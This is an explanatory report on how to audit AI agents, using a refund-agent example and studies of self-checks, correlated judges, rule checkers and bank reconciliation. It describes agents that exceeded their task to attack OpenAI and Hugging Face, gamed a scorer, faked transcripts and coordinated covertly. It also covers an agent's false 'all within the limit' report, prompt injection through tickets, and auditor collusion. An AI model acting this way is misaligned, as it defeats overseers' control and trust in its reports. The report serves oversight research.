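| Field | Entry 9 | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Time and outcome | 15:10; the search succeeded | Recorder |
| Requester | The refund agent, on behalf of the manager | Recorder |
| Question | "Did any refund exceed $200, and did any request get no reply?" | Agent, copied from its tool call |
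| Rule | At most $200 per refund, as in force that day | Recorder |
| Range and cut-off | Entries 1 to 8; cut-off 8 | Recorder |
| Completeness | All eight entries returned in full | Recorder |
| Fingerprint of the result | A 64-character code computed from the returned text | Recorder |
| Conclusion | "B's $240 in entry 4 was over the limit. C may have been paid twice; entry 6 got no reply." | Agent |

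The requester field names both the agent and the person it was acting for. DICOM also requires both the person and the process to be identified if the recorder knows them. GitLab usually lists a service account as the author of an agent's actions and adds the human who started the session in the details. Without the person's name, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had checked its log on its own initiative or because someone had asked.

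The entry should include the question and the rule, because a conclusion such as "no problems found" means little without them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends fixing the policy, its version, the scope and the decision rule before anyone reaches a verdict. If the recorder copies the question from the tool call, an agent that searches for refunds over $300 and finds none can't later claim to have checked the $200 limit.

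The range a search covers is different from the number of results it returns. A search for refunds over $200 would cover entries 1 to 8 but return only entry 4. A search for the word "error" would cover the same range and return nothing. The range would show that the agent had searched the whole session, though with a poor query.

Many search tools also limit how many results they return. 1claw's *Audit log (agents)*, the documentation for a service that stores passwords and other secrets for agents, gives an example request with a limit of 20 events. The sample reply contains the events and a count. An agent that got back 20 events and a count of 20 might not know whether there was a 21st. The completeness field should therefore show whether the tool reached its limit and whether it shortened any entries.

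To check the fingerprint, an investigator repeats the search on entries 1 to 8, computes the fingerprint of the returned text and compares it with the one in entry 9. If they match, the tool returned the $240 figure to the agent. This works only if the tool always returns the same entries in the same format, so the shop also has to keep the version of the tool that the agent used.

The agent reaches its conclusion after the search returns, but the recorder can't add it to an existing entry because the log is append-only. The recorder could hold entry 9 until the agent gives its conclusion, and write "none given" if the agent calls another tool first, but a crash during the wait would lose the record of the search. It is safer to write the search immediately as entry 9 and the conclusion as entry 10, with a reference back to entry 9.

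Either way, the entry should mark the conclusion as the agent's own statement, since it may be wrong even if every other field is right. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts a person's phone reminders and saves a log of each run. The log includes the period examined, how much data was available, the agent's findings, and its reasons for each decision. This is close to the format above and suggests that such entries are practical, although the system was tested only on one author's own data. But the agent saves the log itself, so nothing separates its conclusions from independently recorded facts.

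The shop can test its format before relying on it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes writing out common audit questions in advance, along with the records each one requires and the expected answer. One example query lists final claims with no supporting evidence. The shop could write a similar query to list every report that claims a check without citing a self-query entry. A program can answer it easily if the agent has to give the entry number in its report, as in "checked in entry 9".

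### Whether the agent should have access at all

All of this assumes that the agent is allowed to read its log. Requirement 10.3.1 of the payment card standard limits read access to people with a job-related need, because logs contain sensitive information. The standard also warns, in a passage that WithPCI reproduces, that an attacker can use log information to learn about a system in order to attack it. The council's *AI Principles* likewise say that AI systems should not have access to information they don't need for their work.

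To check its reports, the refund agent needs to read its own session, but not other agents' sessions or last month's complaints. If it had wider access, a customer could write a ticket that tricks it into searching for other people's refunds and including them in its reply. Limiting the search tool to the current session would prevent the agent from retrieving other sessions, although it could still reveal details of other tickets in the same session.

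An agent also takes some risk when it reads its own session, because the log contains the text of each customer-written ticket. If ticket B included a hidden instruction to approve a larger refund, the agent would read that instruction again each time it retrieved entry 3. For the $200 check, the tool could leave out the ticket text and return only the refund requests and replies. The recorder would then note the omission in the completeness field.

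Current products differ in how much access they give agents. 1claw lets agents see their own access history, but the same request can return other events from the organisation that the agent has permission to see, though never the secrets themselves. PolicyLayer describes a tool for Agent OS, published as a Microsoft package, that lets an agent query an audit trail of attempted actions, policy decisions and approvals. PolicyLayer classes the tool as low-risk because it only reads data, but warns that uncontrolled access can leak sensitive information. GitLab is stricter, because a user needs the Owner role for the top-level group to view a group's AI audit events, and a firm would have little reason to give an ordinary agent that role. The feature is still in beta, and event storage is off by default.

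"Low-risk" seems right for a tool that returns one session's refund amounts, but less so for one that returns every agent's approvals and policy decisions. An agent with that access could learn which actions the firm's controls tend to block or allow. The *AI Principles* recommend that firms treat AI systems as potential malicious insiders when planning for threats, and a firm that did so would probably not show an agent how its monitors work.

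Denying access altogether would also be a problem, because the agent would still answer its manager's questions, but from whatever remained in its context, which is how it wrote entry 8. The shop could avoid this by having the harness search the log and pass the agent only the findings, such as "entry 4: $240, over the limit". The agent would then have no job-related need to read the log directly, and the recorder would list the harness as the requester.

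If the shop restricts access, the recorder should log both successful and refused requests. The Common Criteria provide for this at the basic level. A refused search for another agent's session may be a harmless mistake or the first sign that someone has manipulated the agent through a ticket.

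## How much a second check by the same or a similar model adds

A record of a self-query can show that the refund agent searched entries 1 to 8 before it reported, but not how likely the agent was to repeat its first mistake. If the agent paid $240 because it misunderstood the limit, it will probably approve the payment again when it rereads entry 4. A second agent built on the same or a similar model might approve it too.

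### Common-cause misses

A common-cause miss is an error that two checkers both overlook for the same reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Two checkers can fail together because they share a faulty part, such as a model, but even checkers that share no parts can do so because some cases are hard for everyone.

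Suppose each of two checkers misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. At r = 0 the misses are unrelated, and at r = 1 the checkers always miss the same faults. Then:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that two independent checkers both miss the fault, and the second is the increase due to correlation. The second checker therefore catches a share (1 − r)(1 − p) of the faults that the first one missed. The table uses p = 10%.

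| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | About 5% | About 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At r = 1 the shop pays for a second check and gets nothing from it.

For a larger group of n checkers, the same correlation gives an effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is how many independent checkers would give an equally steady average verdict. At r = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2n / (n + 1), which is always less than 2. Three checkers are then worth 1.5 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8, and 99 are worth 1.98.

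### Rereading the refund log

When the refund agent rereads its log, it has some information it lacked when it paid ticket B, because it sees the whole session at once, including the bank's replies. It may also start with a fresh context. Both are reasons to expect r to be below 1. But it is still the same model, with the same tools and the same understanding of the rule.

How much the second reading helps depends on why the agent made the mistake. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for refunds over $200 and the agent wrongly pays 100 of them. In 46 cases, the wording of the ticket leads the model to leave postage out when it checks the amount against the limit, and it would do so on every reading. The other 54 are random slips, which occur in 5.7% of the remaining 954 cases.

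On a second reading, the agent catches about 51 of the 54 slips and none of the 46 misreadings. That leaves 49 wrong payments, or 4.9% of the 1,000, which is what the formula gives at r = 0.44. The correlation of 0.44 is therefore an average over slips, where it is close to 0, and misreadings, where it is 1. A self-audit would probably catch the $240 payment if it was a slip, but not if the agent misread the limit. Entry 4 gives no reason for the payment, so the manager can't tell from the log which it was.

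In this example a third reading would be almost useless, because nearly all the remaining faults are misreadings. That result assumes that no reading will catch certain faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare this model with one in which each fault has its own level of difficulty, a comparison prompted by a comment from Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. Both models have p = 10% and r = 0.4375. With three checkers, all of them miss 4.65% of faults in the first model and 3.20% in the second. With nine checkers, the figures are 4.64% and 0.94%. Measurements on pairs of checkers can't distinguish the two models, so a shop that knows r still doesn't know whether repeated audits would help.

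Experiments on test questions suggest that a model adds little by checking its own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing answers until a verifier accepted one. The gain was smallest when a model verified its own answers, slightly larger when the verifier came from the same family of models, and largest when it came from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

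One possible reason is that newer models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A second check may therefore repeat one the model has already made. However, the verifiers in this study saw only the problem and the answer. The refund agent also gets new evidence, such as the timeout in entry 6, and might gain more from a second check.

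*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In one comparison, a panel of other models picked better answers on all seven benchmarks than DeepSeek-V3.2 did when it judged its own candidates. Some of that advantage may come from using several judges instead of one.

### Judging one's own work

Where an action appears in a conversation also affects how a model judges it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The action appeared in a user message in a new conversation in the baseline, and as the model's own earlier output in the other conditions.

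Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In the code correctness test, baseline ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). The AUC fell to 0.92 when a model rated code from its previous message and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one message. In another setting, models were five times more likely to approve code in which they had followed a malicious instruction. The bias was strongest for actions the model had actually produced, and giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias.

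The shop can easily apply this result. Instead of asking "was that within the limit?" at the end of the session, the harness can open a new conversation and supply the log as material to review. If the agent searches its log mid-session, its original request to pay $240 may still be in its context as its own message. Khullar and colleagues did not test this kind of mid-session search.

Models may also prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines this self-preference as a model rating its own text higher than text by others when human readers find the two equally good. The paper found this bias in the models it tested, and fine-tuning that made a model better at recognising its own text also strengthened the bias.

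Later papers dispute how large the effect is:

- *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises earlier tests for using few models, or for drawing the judges and the judged from the same pool.
- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier figures mixed bias with quality, since a strong model compared with a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own answers every time.
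- *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong pattern of leading models favouring their own family.

The self-attribution experiments largely avoid this dispute because they compare ratings of the same action. They are also closer to a self-audit, in which the agent only decides whether $240 was allowed and doesn't choose between texts.

### Panels of different models

A team that distrusts the agent's second reading could ask several other models. The best-known measurement of how many independent opinions a group of models provides comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent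 to 2.18 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, but on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors.

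Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with newer models. Their main panel of ten judgements came from five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways, and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were far more accurate but shared more of their remaining errors. In every row of the table except the first, the panel picked the better of two responses.

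| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence task | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Kohli, choice of response | 9 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and open-weight | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

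A panel with a lower effective number of independent judges can still be more accurate. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, but their vote was more accurate than that of the mixed panel of eleven because each model made so few errors.

A weak checker with different faults can still be useful beside a strong one. On average, the six leading models in the study were wrong 11% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.44 with one another. The five open-weight models were wrong 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. The formula for two checkers with different error rates implies that two leading models would both be wrong in about 5.5% of cases, and a leading model and an open-weight one in about 4.8%. But the mixed pair would disagree in about 35% of cases, against 11% for the two leading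 models. A manager who had to settle each disagreement would do more than three times the work to prevent less than one more shared error per hundred cases.

A model from a different company is not necessarily an independent check. Kohli found that pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

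This seems to conflict with the finding that models from another family make the best verifiers. The likely explanation is that the judges in these panels assessed material from elsewhere, while the verifiers assessed answers from their own family, which tended to contain mistakes they would have made themselves. The shop's situation is like the verifiers', so a different model would probably audit the refund agent better than the same model would, but would probably be less independent than its brand name suggests.

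None of these panels audited an agent's log. The nearest evidence on misread rules is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested a set of models on legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. If the wording of the shop's limit misleads one model, it may well mislead the next one.

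### Three kinds of independence

An audit can also fail when the auditor and the agent use different models. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, what the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. On the evidence axis, an agent's own narrative scores 0 and a log from attested hardware scores 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Evidence |
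|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The provider's log |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited firm pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | A signed and witnessed log |
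| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No trained model, and a separate route to the data | A log from attested hardware |

If a vendor won't disclose which model its auditing product uses, the second grade can't go above 1. This caution seems sensible given the hidden similarity between the Google and Writer models.

Under the weakest-link rule, the audit as a whole gets the lowest of its three grades. Even if a regulator appoints an auditor with full legal powers, the audit gets 0 if that auditor uses the agent's own model and relies on the agent's own reports. When the refund agent audits itself from a log it can't edit, the audit gets 0 for control, 0 for shared parts and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is also 0.

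Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate what their model implies for an agent that checks a firm's purchases, under four faults and three kinds of audit. In "self-attestation", the agent reports on itself with no other evidence. In the internal audit, a second team uses an agent from the same model family and reads the provider's log. In the external audit, a separate firm uses another vendor's model and a fixed program, and reads attested records.

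| Fault that the agent missed | Self-attestation | Same-family internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note suppresses a warning | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payee details | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

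Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from parameters they chose, not from measurements of a real agent, as they say repeatedly. To get 5.9%, they assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a common cause and that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. With p = 10%, the first assumption means that the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first one missed, and 60% of that is 5.9%. Other plausible values for the two assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

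The external audit's figures are just as sensitive. Its 77.3% depends on the assumption that another vendor's model and a fixed program together miss very few of the faults the agent misses, even among faults the program doesn't address. Without that assumption, the figure drops to 45.8%.

The zeros also come from assumptions. The internal audit scores 0% on the last two faults because the model assumes they can't be seen in a log that the provider could rewrite. Self-attestation scores 0% partly because the model gives no credit for self-review, even if the agent finds a fault. That is too harsh for the refund agent, which could reread entry 4 and admit that $240 was over the limit, as OpenAI's work on confessions suggests some AI models would. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything the human members of an audit team might spot themselves.

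Even so, one comparison in the study is useful for deciding what to buy. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family and witnessed records scores 8.9% on its worst fault, while an internal team with different technology and attested records scores 51.6%. On these assumptions, what the auditor shares with the agent matters much more than who employs the auditor.

### Objections to the weakest-link rule

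Taking the lowest grade makes sense against an attacker, who needs to defeat only one axis to get an undeserved clean report. They can capture the auditor, rely on a shared blind spot, or alter the evidence. The argument is less convincing for the $240 refund if that was an accident, because nobody chose the weakest axis to attack.

The rule also treats a 2 on one axis as worth about as much as a 2 on another, but the definitions don't ensure this. Splitting one level of control into two would change the grades of some audits even if the audits themselves stayed the same.

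Grading an audit by its lowest axis score also hides its strengths on the other two axes. Among audits with a grade of 1, the modelled detection rate for the worst fault ranges from 0% to 51.6%. The internal team with different technology has the 51.6% rate, compared with 45.8% for an audit that scores 2 on every axis, so a buyer who accepted only grade 2 or above would reject the better audit.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested alternatives to the minimum on all 64 combinations of grades. Averaging the three grades was clearly worse, since it overstated the worst-case protection in 92.2% of combinations, against 26.6% for the minimum. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6% and ranked the audits slightly better, but it understated the protection more often. They keep the minimum mainly because it is easy to read and shows the weak spot, and they want auditors to publish all three grades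 beside it. The three grades are more informative, since the shop can see from "0, 0, 1" that better logging alone won't fix a self-audit.

### Fixed rules

A short program can compare each refund with $200 without using the agent's model or any other, but it checks only what someone wrote it to check.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, compared the two kinds of checker on a simulated refund desk. He took correct runs by a scripted agent and inserted one fault into each, producing 50 examples of each of six fault types. A program with eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types, including refunds of an unauthorised amount, and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. It caught no faults of the other two types, because no rule covered them. In one, the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. In the other, it added an invented promise to its reply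 to the customer.

A language model with 14 billion parameters, told to check each step, also caught every unauthorised refund without a false alarm. It caught every case of the unread policy too, but only 18% of the invented promises. Taking a majority vote over three samples from the same model did not measurably improve the results, as one would expect if the samples mostly missed the same faults. A smaller model flagged nearly every fault but also all 100 correct runs, so its flags did not help tell faulty runs from correct ones.

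The weak results on invented promises are a concern for entry 8, because "all within the limit" is also an unsupported statement in a closing message. But entry 8 should be easier to catch because it contradicts an amount in the log. The study doesn't measure how well a model catches its own misunderstandings, since a script produced the runs and Mohammadi chose the faults.

When a rule is precise, programs tend to agree with people more often than models do. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary software, a fixed program matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, and a model judge matched it on 95. The program could read the exact state of the software, while the judge worked from screenshots. Model judges can also flag far too many violations. On four policies that required interpretation, the judge in *PROBE* (2026) flagged 77% of 207 cases as violations,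 while people flagged 20%.

Some rules can't be reduced to a program. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a rule on disclosing conflicts of interest. Code can check whether a disclosure went out within three days, but deciding whether a conflict is important enough to disclose takes judgement. A program that only looked for the word "conflict" would pass disclosures that nobody had assessed. The paper found that models are unreliable at deciding which parts of a rule code should check, and that different models err in opposite directions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) recommends stating explicitly which parts those are. For the shop, code can check "at most $200", but a rule such as "refund only reasonable complaints" would need a person or a model.

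Writing more rules also has a drawback. After seeing the results, Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that required the steps to follow a set order. It caught all 50 cases of the unread policy. But on runs by a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original eight rules had passed.

A fixed program can also repeat a misunderstanding by whoever wrote it. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a company's written policy into checking code, including code for a rule on where refunds must go. If the model misread the shop's limit in the same way as the refund agent, the program would repeat the error on every ticket. *NOMOS* (2026) cites one measurement of model-written rules, from a system called AgentSpec, with 95.56% precision (nearly all flags were correct) and 70.96% recall (the rules missed 29% of what they should have flagged). A person could make the same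 kind of mistake, particularly if one employee wrote both the agent's instructions and the check. The shop can guard against this by testing the program on a few refunds with known answers, such as $199, $200, $201, and $190 plus $20 postage.

A fixed program may also share the agent's source of information, so Ghanem and Al-Bander grade it by how it gets its data. If it reads the harness's log, it misses whatever the log leaves out, including the reply missing from entry 6.

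## What verification from outside the agent has to supply

To find the shop's extra $80, someone has to ask the bank, because neither a second model nor a fixed program can find it by rereading the refund log. An accountant, an audit firm or a government inspector could do this, as long as they choose their own questions, get some of their evidence from outside the log and reach their own verdict.

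### Questions the agent did not choose

In the search recorded as entry 9, the agent asked whether any refund exceeded $200 and whether any request got no reply. Those were good questions, but an auditor would start from what the shop owes its customers and its manager. The auditor would ask whether each customer got the right amount, once, whether anyone got money without a ticket, and whether the manager got a true report. To answer the last question, the auditor would look at entry 8.

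An auditor can also read entry 9, which the agent's search could not have returned, and judge whether the agent's conclusion follows from what the search did return. The conclusion does follow, but entry 9 comes after entry 8, so the agent checked only after it had reported.

The auditor should also choose the sessions, because a shop that chooses ten itself can pick ten without problems. Drawing ten at random avoids this if the list of sessions is complete, which the auditor can check against the bank's ledger, for example.

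### Reconciliation with the bank

Reconciliation means comparing the agent's log with another party's record of the same events. For example, an auditor checking a shop's books against its bank's ledger should get the ledger directly from the bank, since the shop could edit a copy before passing it on.

The quickest check is to compare the totals, $520 in the ledger and $440 in the log, which shows the $80 gap. But the auditor has to match the payments one by one, because totals can agree by accident. Suppose the log also showed a successful $80 refund to a customer D that the bank had actually refused. Both totals would be $520, even though C had received $80 too much and D had received nothing.

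| Payment in the bank's ledger | Matching entry | Reply in the log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 to A | 2 | Success | The records agree |
| $240 to B | 4 | Success | The records agree, but the payment is $40 over the limit |
| $80 to C | 6 | None | The bank paid, but no confirmation reached the log |
| $80 to C | 7 | Success | The records agree, but C had already received $80 |

The two $80 payments need to be matched to entries 6 and 7 with care, because the customer and amount are the same. The payment times may show which is which, but a unique reference number on each refund would be better. If the harness had sent the same number with the retry, a bank that checks for repeats could also have refused to pay C twice.

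The ledger covers only one account, so it would not show a refund that the agent paid as store credit. A payment made just before midnight may appear under the next day's date, so it can seem to be missing until the auditor checks the following page.

### Looking for missing entries

An auditor can check whether the logged refunds took place by looking up each one in the ledger. To find unlogged payments, the auditor must start from the ledger and look for each payment in the log. If the agent had paid a fourth customer by a route that bypassed the recorder, only the second comparison would reveal it.

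With four payments, the auditor can check them all. With a year's payments, they may have to take a random sample. If a share m of the payments has no log entry, a sample of n payments will include at least one of them with a probability of:

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − m)^n

| Share of payments with no log entry | Sample of 20 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
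| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

A clean sample of 100 is therefore good evidence that the log isn't missing 5% of the payments, but weak evidence that it isn't missing one in a thousand. A single missing payment could be for $50,000, so it makes sense to check every large payment and sample the small ones.

This test needs a second record, and some actions don't leave one. If the agent reads a customer's file or deletes a note on the shop's own computer, no bank or customer has a record of it. An auditor might find something in the operating system's records or in a backup, but both belong to the shop.

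### Re-performance

In re-performance, the auditor repeats a selected step and compares the result with the original. For entry 4, they would read ticket B, work out what the customer was owed, and compare the amount with the limit. They can't repeat the payment without sending more money, so they would need a copy of the system connected to a dummy bank.

Running the agent again on a copy of ticket B can also show why it paid too much. In the earlier example of 100 wrong payments, about 49 would recur on a second run, 46 of them because the agent misread the limit. If the wrong payment recurs, there is therefore a 94% chance that the misreading caused it, and the shop should look for the same mistake in other sessions.

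The copy has to use the same model version, instructions and tools, so the shop must keep them. Even then, the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how an evaluation works. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a rerun is useful evidence but not an exact repeat.

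### A named person who answers for the opinion

A person who signs an audit opinion can lose money, work or a reputation over it, which gives the signer a reason to check and the manager someone to question. Nobody can sue the refund agent or take away its licence if entry 8 is wrong.

For the refund session, a useful opinion might read: "I compared every payment from the refund account that day with the log. One refund was $40 over the limit. The shop paid C $80 too much. I did not examine any other account." The last sentence keeps the manager from relying on the opinion for accounts the auditor didn't check. A model could do most of the matching, but the auditor's signature adds little if the auditor had no time to look at the model's work or if the shop withheld the ledger.

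### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders have used several of these methods on an incident far larger than the refund session. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

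OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records almost by chance. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI investigated internally and then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and from this OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the attack, which it had not learned from its own records alone.

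Hugging Face investigated from the victim's side, with help from outside forensic specialists. The often-repeated figure of about 17,600 actions comes from its reconstruction of the attack from logs, and also appears in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The figure counts attack steps, so it isn't comparable with counts of agents or messages from OpenAI's side.

A victim's logs can show what an intruder did, but they are weaker evidence of why. After Hugging Face published its technical post-mortem, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to their test and may not have considered this cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which had access to the agents' transcripts, reports instead that the attack appears to have been mainly an attempt to learn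 how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

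| Record | What the investigators had | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' message board | More than 70,000 messages and files, copied on 20 July | Messages sent by other channels; possible edits or deletions before the copy |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300, including the reasoning the models wrote | Parts lost when the agents' environments restarted; some transcripts cut off early |
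| Times of individual actions | Approximate start and end times for each transcript | The investigators estimated the times between and checked their method against 20 exact ones |
| Events after 13 July | Outside the agreed scope | OpenAI reports that agents compromised its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July |

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that had used the board without leaving those signs. When the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped.

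The investigators then tested for missing entries by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. The test could not detect messages that never reached the board, but the investigators' scans of the transcripts suggested that other channels carried only a small minority of the communication.

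Some transcripts were false in places. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so they looked for ways to fake, edit or delete them. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had made a tool call appear to run one command when it ran another. An agent that searched such a transcript later would have found the fake command. The investigators found only small experiments in faking, which were easy to spot, and no successful deletions, but they couldn't rule out that some agents had deleted records.

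That conclusion is reasonable for the period they studied. They argue that ambitious tampering would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and they saw none. The conclusion is less certain for the message board, because agents had gained administrator rights on the machines running it by 19 July, one day before OpenAI made the copy. The transcripts from that later period were out of scope.

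### Using AI to read the records

Three people could not have read all of the more than one thousand transcripts in six days, or even in six months, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They relied on agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search for patterns and pick out passages for the humans to read. These agents often managed teams of other agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

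The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

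Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader made this worse, because the same model ran roughly 5% of the agents in the attack and could have missed the same things they did. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific case of this.

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless say that the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had, which seems right. Some findings are still weaker than others. Anyone with the data could draw another 100 messages and trace them back, which takes only a few hours of human work. But a description of the agents as a group rests on thousands of judgements by the analysis model, most of which no human has checked. An auditor who uses AI should therefore say which findings a person has confirmed in the original records, as this report does for some of its limitations.

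The investigators also did not examine some questions because they were outside the agreed scope. They did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which they hadn't seen before publication. According to one heading in that report, the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The investigators thought one of these safeguards, which screens for dangerous cyber activity, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was not part of their task.

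### Testing whether the record understates the risk

In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about such incidents to a US Senate subcommittee. He argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). On 14 October, METR proposed a way to collect these facts. Outside investigators would first survey the misbehaviour that a developer has already recorded, then test whether that record understates the risk.

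The second part matters because a survey can count only what somebody noticed and logged. If a monitor catches a share d of all cases, then:

estimated number of cases = recorded cases / d

The log gives the number of recorded cases but not d. One way to estimate d is to plant faults and see what share the monitor catches. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, one model caught 18% of 50 planted invented promises. If the shop used that model as its monitor and it recorded 9 invented promises in a month, the real number would be about 50 (9 / 0.18). This estimate is rough because only 50 cases were planted, and a real number anywhere from about 30 to 100 would be plausible.

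Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an assessment of a model is reliable. One is to plant faults and see whether the assessment catches them, and the other is to check whether the model is capable of fooling the tests. Both are needed, because planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones, and nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of. A model that can recognise the planted cases could also behave well on those and badly elsewhere.

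Even a complete log lacks the answers to some questions about risk. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called in July for investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances. An agent that never had access to a bank account leaves no record of what it would have done with one. To find out, someone has to set up that situation and run the model in it.

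The second part therefore requires much deeper access than the first. A survey needs transcripts, incident reports and people who can explain them. A test also needs the models, the monitors and enough computing power to run them together. In the July call, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

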